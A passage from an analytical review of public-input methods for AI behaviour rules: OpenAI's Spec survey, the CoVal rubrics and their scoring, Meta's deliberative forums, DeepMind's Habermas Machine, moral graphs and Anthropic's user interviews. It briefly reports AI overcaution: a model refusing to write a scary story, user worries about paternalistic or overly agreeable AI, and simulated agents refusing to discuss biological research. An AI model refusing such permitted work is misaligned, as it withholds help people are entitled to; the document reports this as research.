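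OpenAI says in the October text that it is exploring how to let adults generate erotica. It traces the demand to users and developers who asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Spec came out in May 2024, so the survey added support for something OpenAI was already considering.

OwnYourAI describes the change on political content as "one of" those adopted, so there were others. Two passages in the October Spec are plausible candidates. One is an example in which the model agrees to write a paragraph criticising conversion therapy, which fits the disagreement over pseudoscience. The other is an instruction to respond supportively to indirect expressions of suicidal intent, as the researcher-led loop had suggested. But OpenAI doesn't attribute either passage to the survey, and could have had other reasons to write them.

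OpenAI's summary of the August 2026 Spec update gives no sign that the company has reconsidered the proposals it turned down. The summary, in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, lists changes on relationships between teenagers and the assistant, false premises, and the model's statements about its own capabilities, plus some smaller edits. It does not mention political persuasion or erotica.

### CoVal: collecting the reasons as criteria

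A ranking shows which answer people preferred but not why. Someone who ranked an answer first may have valued its neutrality, its length or a single sentence. CoVal, a dataset that Hitzig and colleagues released in January 2026, is an attempt to record these reasons in a form that others can check. It consists of rubrics, which are lists of weighted written criteria for scoring an AI model's answer.

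The criteria come from the second half of the original exercise. After ranking the four answers, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

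Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were irrelevant, unclear or contradictory, such as a request to be neutral and also take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. About 17 people contributed to each prompt, so the margins of error are wide.

Hitzig and colleagues released the data in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict, while CoVal-core keeps at most four per prompt. To make CoVal-core, they used language models and human review to merge criteria that repeated an idea and select highly rated ones that were compatible with each other.

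The manager's question about avoiding women shows the effect of this selection. The full rubric gives positive weight both to a clear moral objection to discrimination and to a neutral tone that does not scold. The core version includes neither. Its four criteria are that the model should warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of having women in leadership, and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed at men. An answer could meet all four without telling the manager that discrimination is wrong. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. In this case it also leaves out a moral question on which the participants' criteria favoured different answers.

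### How the scoring rule weighs a criterion

In the full version, an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest sum that any answer could achieve. The weight of each criterion is

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

The fourth root gives more influence to criteria that more people rated, but the influence added by each further rater shrinks quickly. An invented rubric with three criteria illustrates this.

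| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Fourth root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made, popular | 6 | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| Written and rated by one participant | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Ready-made, unpopular | −6 | 16 | 2 | −12 |

The best answer satisfies the two positive criteria and avoids the negative one, for a sum of 22. An answer that satisfies only the popular criterion scores 12/22, or 55 per cent, and one that satisfies only the single participant's criterion scores 45 per cent. If Hitzig and colleagues had added up the ratings instead, the popular criterion would weigh 96 and the single participant's 10. If they had used the plain average, the single participant's criterion would weigh 10 and the popular one 6.

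So one person who feels strongly has almost as much influence as 16 people who care moderately. This may be justified, because a participant may notice something important that the ready-made list left out. But the comparison is uneven because the 16 people rated a criterion somebody else had chosen, and their average includes ratings from anyone who disliked it, while a personal criterion has only its author's rating.

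Personal criteria are also numerous. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six ready-made criteria, then about nine of the 15 criteria on a typical prompt had a single rater. Suppose those nine are each rated 8, and the six ready-made ones average 5 across 17 raters. The personal criteria would then have a total weight of 72, and the ready-made ones about 61. With these hypothetical but plausible ratings, most of the score would come from criteria that only one person had considered.

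The core version scores answers more simply, by the share of its criteria that each answer satisfies. A criterion that barely made the list therefore counts as much as the most popular one.

### How well the scores predict preferences

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores in a separate study with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants from 31 countries. For 140 of the prompts, participants ranked three answers: the one the original crowd had ranked highest, a version that a model had rewritten to satisfy more of the full rubric, and a version rewritten only to be more helpful and clear.

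The answer with the higher score won a little over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons, where chance would give 50. This held for both versions of CoVal and for both old and new participants. No score can match everyone when people disagree, so the natural benchmark is how often two participants agree, which Hitzig and colleagues plot beside their result. If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best possible score matches 70 per cent of them, while two people picked at random agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

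Hitzig and colleagues also averaged each answer's position across participants to produce a combined ranking. CoVal-full put 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as this ranking, and CoVal-core 76 per cent. These figures are higher than those for individual rankings because averaging removes the disagreement between participants.

Together, the two results allow a rough estimate of how divided people were. Suppose that every comparison split the participants 72 to 28 and that the score matched the majority's choice three times in four. The score would then match 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61 per cent of individual choices, close to what Hitzig and colleagues found. Two participants would agree about 60 per cent of the time. If real comparisons were anything like this, the rubric score predicts a person's choice about as well as another participant's choice would. That is respectable for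 a simple formula, but far from a reliable guide to what any particular user wants.

The scores did worse on the original four answers, even though the participants who ranked those answers had also written the criteria. CoVal-full matched the crowd's order on 61 per cent of pairs of these answers, and CoVal-core on 58 per cent. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare because the answers differed. But they also found that larger gaps in score predict preferences better, so the original answers should have been easier to order because their scores had a wider range. Perhaps people in the later study liked the rewritten answers more than the originals, and the rewriting also raised the scores. If so, a score could get two of the three comparisons right without capturing much about values.

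The 61 per cent is also surprisingly low beside the Model Spec Ranker's 80. If both figures count pairs, a model applying OpenAI's text predicted the rankings better than the participants' own criteria did. That would fit the suspicion that the ranker was using general information about what people like. But OpenAI may have calculated its figure differently.

Hitzig and colleagues also scored answers from five models of the GPT-5 family. All scored above 50 per cent, the reasoning versions did better than their chat counterparts, and an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests came last. The rubrics make it easy to see why scores differ. In the conversation about being gay, the chat model lost points because it did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love and did not supply enough conversation starters and a script. A reader who thinks a model should not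 tell parents to express unconditional love can remove that criterion and see whether the order of the models changes. Hitzig and colleagues regard CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to produce long answers that merely satisfy the listed criteria.

### Judging answers without seeing the rule

The main weakness of the 2025 study is that participants judged answers one prompt at a time and never saw the rules that OpenAI inferred from their judgements. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, so "our interpretation may not perfectly match their intent". It says that checking this would require going back to ask people about the proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

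OpenAI had considered asking about rules directly. When it published the first Spec in 2024, it said it would try to learn whether policymakers, institutions and experts supported the individual rules. About 1,000 people later reviewed proposed rules in pilot studies described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). For the August study, OpenAI chose sample answers instead because they let it examine people's detailed reasoning on many specific cases and compare that reasoning with its own principles and the ranker's explanations.

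There is good reason to ask people to rank sample answers, because they can usually tell whether they like an answer but find it hard to foresee the consequences of a general rule. If Anthropic's participants had seen their model's refusal to write a scary story next to a decent ghost story, many would probably have picked the story.

Many different rules fit the same choices. Suppose participants read a message from a grieving user and prefer an answer that suggests a counsellor. A drafter might infer that the model should recommend professional help whenever it discusses emotional topics, only when the user is grieving, or only when the user seems to have nobody to talk to. Participants may also have liked the answer for its warmth and barely noticed the suggestion. Their written reasons narrow the possibilities, and the criteria in CoVal narrow them further, but both concern the case at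 hand, while the drafter's rule will apply to thousands of situations that no participant considered.

Judging cases one at a time also hides the effects of a model behaving the same way towards millions of people. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model, and that they did not necessarily think about political targeting at scale. It cites the second point to explain its caution about tailored persuasion, and that caution is reasonable. But participants had given no more thought to the wider consequences when they agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI counts that agreement as support for its text. Their agreement can't be much of an endorsement if the method is too narrow to justify overturning a rule.

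OpenAI could have closed part of this gap when it brought back 685 of the original participants to rank more answers for the CoVal validation. It could have shown some of them a proposed sentence for the Spec, with answers the sentence would favour and others it would rule out, and asked whether this was what they had meant.

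## Discussion before answering: deliberative forums and assemblies

Deliberation lets people consider the wider effects of a rule, which OpenAI's participants had little reason to do when they ranked sample answers. Meta has held three deliberative forums on how chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) should behave, the latest with five other companies.

### How a deliberative poll works

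All three forums used deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues conduct from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the first forum, held over a weekend in October 2023.

1. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. This was also the first survey, in which people rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
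2. Of these, 5,476 said they were interested in an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, which only answered the surveys.
3. Participants received briefing materials with background and arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had vetted the text.
4. They discussed the proposals in small video groups. Software ran the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and stepped in when someone was uncivil.
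5. Each group agreed on questions, and experts with competing views answered them in plenary sessions.
6. Participants and controls then took the second survey.

The control group matters because people change their answers when asked twice. Among American participants, average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell by almost one point, from 5.11 to 4.15. Among the American controls, who had no discussion, it fell by nearly 0.4. The difference, about 0.6 points, is the best estimate of the forum's effect.

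Participants in a deliberative poll answer privately and don't have to reach agreement. The result is a set of figures for each proposal the organisers wrote. A citizens' assembly also brings a cross-section of the public together with experts, but its members write recommendations and usually vote on them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, put the typical size of an assembly at 50 to 200 people. An assembly can give a drafter sentences to use, including some that no organiser had thought of, but a poll gives a better estimate of how many people support each proposal.

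### What participants in four countries wanted from chatbots

1,545 people took part: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Each country held its own forum in its own language. The table gives the percentage in favour of some of the proposals before and after the discussion.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
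| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can access and delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Use the user's emotional cues to give support, only if the user is informed | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76 | 58 → 69 | 55 → 61 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Give responses that some people might find offensive, if users are informed | 56 → 50 | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |
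| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

Participants accepted many chatbot behaviours as long as the user knew about them. Romance was an exception, as it did not gain majority support anywhere even when the user was told. Participants also became less keen on constant disclosure. In the United States, the share who wanted a chatbot to say that it is a bot in every response fell from 34 to 19 per cent, while periodic reminders and a single notice at registration both gained support. Discussion seems well suited to this question, because someone who likes the idea of disclosure may not at first imagine reading the same notice 50 times a day.

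Support can rise without opponents changing their minds. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by more than 11 points, but opposition stayed at about 50 per cent. The increase was matched by a fall in the number of people undecided or in the middle.

Some contradictions remained after a weekend of discussion. After the forum, 78 per cent of Brazilians wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, and 64 per cent said users should be allowed to interact with them in any way they desire within the law. At least 42 per cent must have supported both (78 + 64 − 100). They may have read the second proposal as being about what the law should punish. A drafter who saw only one of these results could claim majority support for a restrictive rule or a permissive one, depending on which result it was.

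The control group makes the effect of the forums look smaller than the before-and-after figures suggest. Among German participants, for instance, average support for chatbots that seem as human as possible without the user knowing fell by 0.69 points, but it also fell by 0.50 among German controls. Chang and colleagues compared the changes in the two groups for 36 proposals in each of four countries. The groups differed significantly in 30 of the 144 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about seven. Discussion therefore changed some opinions, but about four in five comparisons showed no clear effect. With a few hundred people per country, the forums could easily have missed small effects.

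The evidence is strongest for the two proposals about past conversations at the top of the table. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants turned significantly against the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge, and significantly towards their use when the user can access and delete them, compared with the controls. German participants moved in the same directions, but by less.

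### Later forums, and what the companies did

A second forum on AI followed in October 2024. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how proactive, personalised and humanlike AI agents should be. Another 1,033 people were in control groups.

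In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum of 503 people from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the results without giving numbers. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, provided the agent asked about their culture instead of guessing it from location or language. That finding is specific enough to become a rule in a specification. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a parallel round of its Global Dialogues on how far people would trust agents. Stanford plans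 another forum in 2026, with more companies.

It is much harder to find out what the companies changed. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, said Meta was publishing the chatbot results so that other companies, researchers and governments could also benefit. Kris Rose, who then worked on governance at Meta, told Democracy Technologies that the commitment was "very real" but the company was still working out how best to bring such input into its system. Meta has promised to report periodically on how each forum affects its decisions. Its account of the 2025 forum, updated in March 2026, lists findings but names no product or rule that changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the participants' views underscored the importance of what the company was already focusing on.

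Rose, who has since left Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that companies and governments treated many early attempts at public input as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from core governance. OpenAI at least published which proposals from its 2025 survey it had adopted, deferred and refused. The companies in the Stanford forums could publish a similar list for each forum's proposals. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a forum influenced a model.

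Several other recent deliberations were about what AI policy governments should adopt, and they provide little evidence about how a model should answer. In October 2025, Stanford held a poll on Colorado's law on AI in consumer decisions, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the law covers algorithms that make predictions about people, not generative AI. Rose lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI among efforts to feed public views into policy. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* describes a deliberation on AI governance by the civic project vTaiwan, which used Polis to find the statements that most divided people online and then had participants discuss them. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make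 community assemblies part of international AI governance, was still designing its assembly toolkit in September 2026.

### Focus groups and statements drafted by a model

People in a large forum may have very different experiences of AI, and a minority's concerns can disappear in the totals. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind therefore held separate focus groups with women and with Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants in the United States. The groups discussed sample answers from language models, and the researchers developed rules from these discussions. The final stage was a review of the rules.

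The method combines elements of each of the earlier experiments. Participants react to concrete answers, as in OpenAI's study, but they also explain their views to one another and discuss what a rule should be. Bergman and colleagues conclude that this can bring out norms people hold but have not put into words. Focus groups are too small to show how common a view is, even within the community concerned. A drafter can use them to find gaps in a rule, then test those findings in a larger sample.

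*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), from another DeepMind team, describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The members of a small group, who never talk to each other directly, each write a private opinion on a question of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose one. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system produces a revised version in the same way.

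The researchers used people's judgements of earlier drafts to train both models. The second model learned to predict which statements a person with a given opinion would prefer, and the researchers trained the drafting model towards statements that people endorsed. People preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were ordinary participants who were paid a bonus for mediating well. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average.

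A lead of 56 to 44 over amateurs is modest, and a professional mediator might do better. The training signal also rewards statements that people will accept, which can favour soothing wording over an accurate account of what divides them. Tessler and colleagues found, though, that the successful statements included dissenters' views as well as the majority's. Enríquez and colleagues still warn that language models often under-represent minority views in summaries, and want the models kept away from formal decisions.

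The critique step is probably the most useful part for a behaviour specification, because a system like this could show each draft, at little cost, to the people whose views it is meant to summarise. Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments both lacked this step. Having AI agents deliberate in people's place looks less promising. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reports that agents built from real survey records reproduced neither the starting opinions in a South Korean deliberative poll nor the way those opinions changed.

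### Whether considered answers deserve more weight

Supporters of deliberation want its results to count for more than those of an ordinary survey. Chang and colleagues call the final answers "considered judgments", including opinions that stayed the same, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. Giving these answers more weight is plausible if participants end up better informed and if they change their minds for good reasons.

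After the forum, the share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, had risen by 7 points in Brazil and by 16 to 21 points in the other countries. But fewer than half in any country could pick an accurate definition of how AI chatbots work (37 per cent in Brazil and the United States, 47 in Spain and 49 in Germany). Those who couldn't may still have had good reasons for wanting control over their data, which doesn't depend on knowing how a language model works, but their views on what a chatbot can reliably do deserve less confidence.

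Averages can also hide how many individuals changed position. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked at whether people kept their places relative to one another in Meta's 2022 forum on the metaverse and its 2023 forum on chatbots. They used Kendall's τ. Take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who gave the higher rating before still does so after. Then

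τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in reversed order).

If everyone becomes two points more supportive, τ is 1, because their order hasn't changed. On the typical question in the 2023 forum, τ was 0.33 for participants and 0.39 for controls, so about 34 per cent of pairs changed order among people who had deliberated, and about 31 per cent among people who had only answered the survey twice. Goyal and colleagues rightly stress that the difference is consistent, as it appeared on 41 of the 44 questions. But it is also small, and most of the reordering between the two surveys would have happened without any discussion.

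This is a reason to be careful with deliberation results that show only how many people changed their answers. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53 per cent of participants in the vTaiwan deliberation changed their stance on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, but some of them might have done so without deliberating. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which describes online dialogues about how AI assistants should answer difficult questions, reports that support for a policy rose each time participants had evaluated its clauses one by one. That could be the effect of reflection or of growing used to the text.

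Discussion does not reliably bring people's views closer together. In the 2022 forum, disagreement (measured by the variance of the ratings) increased on 39 per cent of the questions among participants and 3 per cent among controls. In 2023 it increased on 9 per cent and fell on the rest. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that the gap between the most extreme members of each group narrowed after discussion, especially when they had first reflected on their views with the help of an AI system.

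A conversation with a model may have some of the same effects as a forum. In the *DeliberationBench* (2026) experiment, people discussed policy questions, including some from Meta's chatbot forum, with a language model. Their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of participants in the original polls, but the spread of opinion grew, whereas it had narrowed in the polls. This suggests that the arguments alone account for part of the change in the averages, and that the narrowing may depend on hearing from other people.

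Little of this evidence shows how long the changes last. In the Meta forums, the second survey came after the final session. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up participants in an American deliberative poll and found that they still voted differently from the control group about a year later, which they attribute to greater political engagement. This doesn't show that participants' opinions about a particular proposal would last as long, and opinions about chatbots may also shift because the products keep changing.

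How much weight a considered answer deserves also depends on its use. A developer that wants to know whether a default will annoy users should ask people who have not studied it, because most users won't have either. A developer that has to defend a rule on the use of private conversations has more reason to rely on people who have heard the objections. Both results are evidence for a preference claim, but the first concerns the current public, while the second concerns the public as it might be if everyone had taken part in the discussion.

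### Briefings, speakers and small groups

Whoever writes the briefing can influence what participants think, so organisers have outsiders review it. For the 2025 forum, reviewers from the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and two Indian academic institutions checked the materials for balance and accuracy. This protects against a one-sided account of a given proposal, but does less about the choice of proposals and experts, or the general impression of AI that participants take from the weekend. In 2023, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, by 4 to 9 points. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on the proposals but not on this question, so the cause is uncertain. Organisers could test a briefing's influence by giving randomly chosen groups different versions.

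Talkative participants are another worry. Stanford's software limits each turn to 45 seconds, which stops long speeches but doesn't make everyone speak. In a 2021 forum of American students on the same platform, Goyal and colleagues found that 28 per cent of participants, on average, said nothing about a given proposal. They used a language model to classify 6,232 statements as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2), then compared each room's average score with its change of opinion. Rooms whose statements were one point more supportive moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a 0 to 10 scale. Among participants who had kept silent, the difference was 1.2 points.

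The silent participants may well have been listening, but their opinions also followed those of the people who spoke. Goyal and colleagues link the changes to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments, because the association was stronger in rooms where speakers justified their views more. But they measured justification by whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes", and a vivid anecdote can persuade people without being a good reason. They also caution that the study can't establish cause. The briefing may have changed people's minds before anyone spoke, and the discussion may only have given them a chance to voice their new opinions.

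People in the same room tend to shift their opinions in the same direction. Ten people who heard the same persuasive speaker therefore provide less information than ten who heard different ones. The tests in Chang and colleagues' report compare individuals, so they may overstate how certain some of the 30 significant results are. The forum had 792 small-group sessions, so one unusual room has little effect on the average. An unusual group could have more effect in a single citizens' assembly of 100 people, and a second assembly on the same question could reach different recommendations.

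### Who turns up

Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and the results as generalisable to each country's population. But only a third of the people YouGov interviewed were interested in taking part, and 39 per cent of those invited turned up. At that rate, if everyone interested had been invited, about 13 per cent of those interviewed would have come. YouGov's panels are also made up of people who signed up to answer surveys.

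The organisers weighted the results by age, gender and education, and also by race in the United States. They also point out that participants and controls gave similar answers in the first survey. But the controls came from the same third of people who had expressed interest, so the comparison can't show how participants differ from everyone who said no. Even within that third, the German participants differed significantly from the controls on 13 of 36 proposals before any discussion. Random assignment should produce about two such differences. Attendance may explain this, since most invited Germans stayed away, while 81 per cent of the controls completed the second survey.

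Self-selection probably matters most for experience with AI. Before the 2023 forum, 60 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, when many Americans had barely heard of one. Support for letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher among American users than non-users. If the true share of users in the population was 30 per cent and the gap was 25 points, the forum would have overstated public support by 7.5 points ((0.6 − 0.3) × 25), more than most of the changes that the discussions produced.

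## Interviews by AI systems, and AI systems that speak for people

Meta's forums took a weekend of each participant's time, and two thirds of the people YouGov approached weren't interested. A language model can interview thousands of people at once, each in their own language and in 15 minutes. Some researchers go further and let a model argue on a person's behalf, or answer for people who were never asked. Each of these uses could make a different inference unreliable.

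| Role of the model | What the person contributes | Inference that becomes weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Answers in their own words | From the recorded response to what the person thinks, because the model chose the follow-up questions and often wrote the summary |
| Representative | An interview or instructions, after which an agent argues for them | From the outcome to the balance of people's views, because some agents argue more effectively than others |
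| Substitute | Nothing | From the responses to the views of any real population |

### Moral graph elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a model to interview people, with support from OpenAI's democratic inputs programme. They were dissatisfied with votes on short statements, such as those in Anthropic's experiment, because two people who both approve of "The AI should be fun" may have quite different things in mind. They wanted to collect values instead. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value.

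They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

1. The participant picks one of three prompts that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The last asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about a choice they have made themselves and what they paid attention to. If they can't think of one, it asks about somebody they admire.
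3. The model condenses the conversation into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes.
4. Software merges cards that express the same value. This left 85.
5. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one card to another. In one example, a person who wanted to instil discipline comes to think that curiosity is a better route to the same personal growth. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.
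6. Where a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the old card to the new one, for a particular context such as advising someone in distress. The cards and their 100 arrows form the moral graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages by the links between them, to find the winning card in each context. Suppose participants judge card A wiser than B and wiser than C, and card D wiser than A. If the software only counted wins, A would beat D by two to one. With PageRank's usual setting, each card gets 0.15 points plus 85 per cent of the points of any card that lost only to it. B and C get 0.15 each, A gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.405, and D gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 = 0.49. D wins because A's points, including those from B and C, count towards its score.

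The method assumes that people who prefer A to B would also prefer D to B. Klingefjord and colleagues think this holds for at least one step, but want more research. The method also gives a lot of power to the few people who compare A with D. If 500 participants read three stories each, they make 1,500 judgements, an average of at most 15 per arrow.

The hope is that the graph can be used to identify expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The card they produced most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. This example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because it covers only one card on one topic.

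### What the fairness ratings leave open

After the process, each participant saw their own card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Of the participants, 89 per cent agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position, and about as many felt well represented. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same 89 per cent as people who endorsed a wiser card over their own. That is a stronger claim, because a participant can accept their card's position as fair and still think their card was the wiser one.

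They also ran two votes on Polis with 300 Americans each, and the moral graph did better on every question they compared, including trust in the process. But people who have just had an attentive conversation about their lives may rate any result favourably. A control group whose cards appeared in random positions would have shown how much the 89 per cent depended on the graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues didn't ask whether participants thought the right people had been consulted. They also couldn't ask about the behaviour of a model trained on the graph, because they had not yet trained one. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories. GPT-4 was instructed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a good enough story might also persuade people of the opposite move. The finished graph contained only one small cycle, but that is reassuring only if participants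 also saw stories for the opposite moves.

One published transcript shows how far an interview can move from a participant's first answer. The participant wrote that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. After several questions about the participant's past, the chatbot offered a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card does not include the participant's view that abortion is wrong. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users, and the participant accepted it "but only with fellow Christians". However, Klingefjord and colleagues propose the graph as a target for training models that everyone uses.

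They regard this as a success, because people's values conflict less than the slogans built on them. That may well be right for a chatbot giving advice, which can respect a user's faith without settling the ethics of abortion. But the participants agreed about what to pay attention to, and a drafter could easily mistake this for agreement about abortion.

The cards may also be less specific than they look. When participants chose values that suited their prompt, they picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for it and 38.3 per cent of the cards written for the other prompts. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations, but the two rates would also be this close if the cards were broad enough to suit almost any conversation.

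### Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 users

Anthropic has used an AI interviewer on a much larger scale. After testing the tool on 1,250 professionals, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview during one week in December 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude asked each person set questions about what they wanted and didn't want from AI, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers.

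Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Each person's main hope went into a single category, while their worries could go into several. The most common hope was to do better work by handing over routine tasks (19 per cent), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (14) and help with managing life (14). Eighty-one per cent said AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped for. The most common worries were unreliability (27 per cent), jobs and the economy (22), and the loss of human autonomy (22).

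Some smaller categories matter more for a behaviour specification. About 12 per cent worried that AI is too restricted or paternalistic, and 11 per cent that it is too agreeable and doesn't push back. A drafter who heard from only one of these groups would probably change the text in a way the other disliked. Individuals were often conflicted about emotional support from AI. Those who valued it were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

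The follow-up questions affected the results. Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity, but named other priorities when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible. Someone who wanted to automate their emails, for example, turned out to want more time with their family. This is an advantage over a fixed questionnaire, which would have recorded only the wish to automate emails. But asking about underlying hopes also encourages loftier answers, and each person's hope could go into only one category. An interviewer who didn't ask the follow-up question could have counted more people as wanting to work faster.

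Unreliability also depends on the coding rule. It is 27 per cent when Claude codes the answers to the question about worries, and 37 per cent when it looks for substantive mentions anywhere in the interview. A larger sample doesn't correct coding errors. Suppose 10 per cent of people have a worry, and the classifier flags 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 13.5 per cent of people in total (0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 90), whether it reads 800 interviews or 80,000.

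Asking only users is the bigger limitation. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had found enough value in Claude to keep using it. People who gave up on Claude because it refused or flattered too much were less likely to see the invitation. According to Anthropic's privacy help page, the interviewer is not available in its business products, so the interviews would have missed people who use Claude only through an employer.

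The first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, gives an idea of how large the difference can be. YouGov ran the survey in November and December 2025 and included people who never use AI. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of non-users. Worry about becoming mentally dependent on AI also differed by 16 points. If the 81,000 had been a random sample, their answers would have had a margin of error of only about a third of a point, so a developer concerned about precision should first address the absence of non-users.

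The gap between the heaviest users and all respondents varies by question. It was small on government involvement in AI, which 74 per cent of the heaviest users and 71 per cent of all respondents wanted. Users may also be the right people to ask about defaults that affect only them, such as how often a chatbot should suggest a break. They are a poor choice for rules on political persuasion or surveillance, where the model's answer may harm people who don't use it.

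Anthropic says the interviews help shape how it builds Claude. In its report on them, it announces a further study of users' wellbeing but doesn't identify any sentence of Claude's constitution, or any trained behaviour, that changed because of the interviews.

### Agents that argue for people

The Habermas Machine drafts a group statement that people then criticise themselves. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, tests a design in which AI also speaks for people in the discussion. An agent interviews a person and then represents them in a written discussion with other agents, while another model drafts and redrafts the policy.

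The first run of the process used invented people. A language model played 368 characters with life stories based on US demographics, and groups of five agents divided a budget among four priorities on a subject such as AI and privacy. Of 6,000 discussions, 5,947 were usable. In the other 53, models refused to discuss biological research.

Anthis and colleagues measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one its character wanted:

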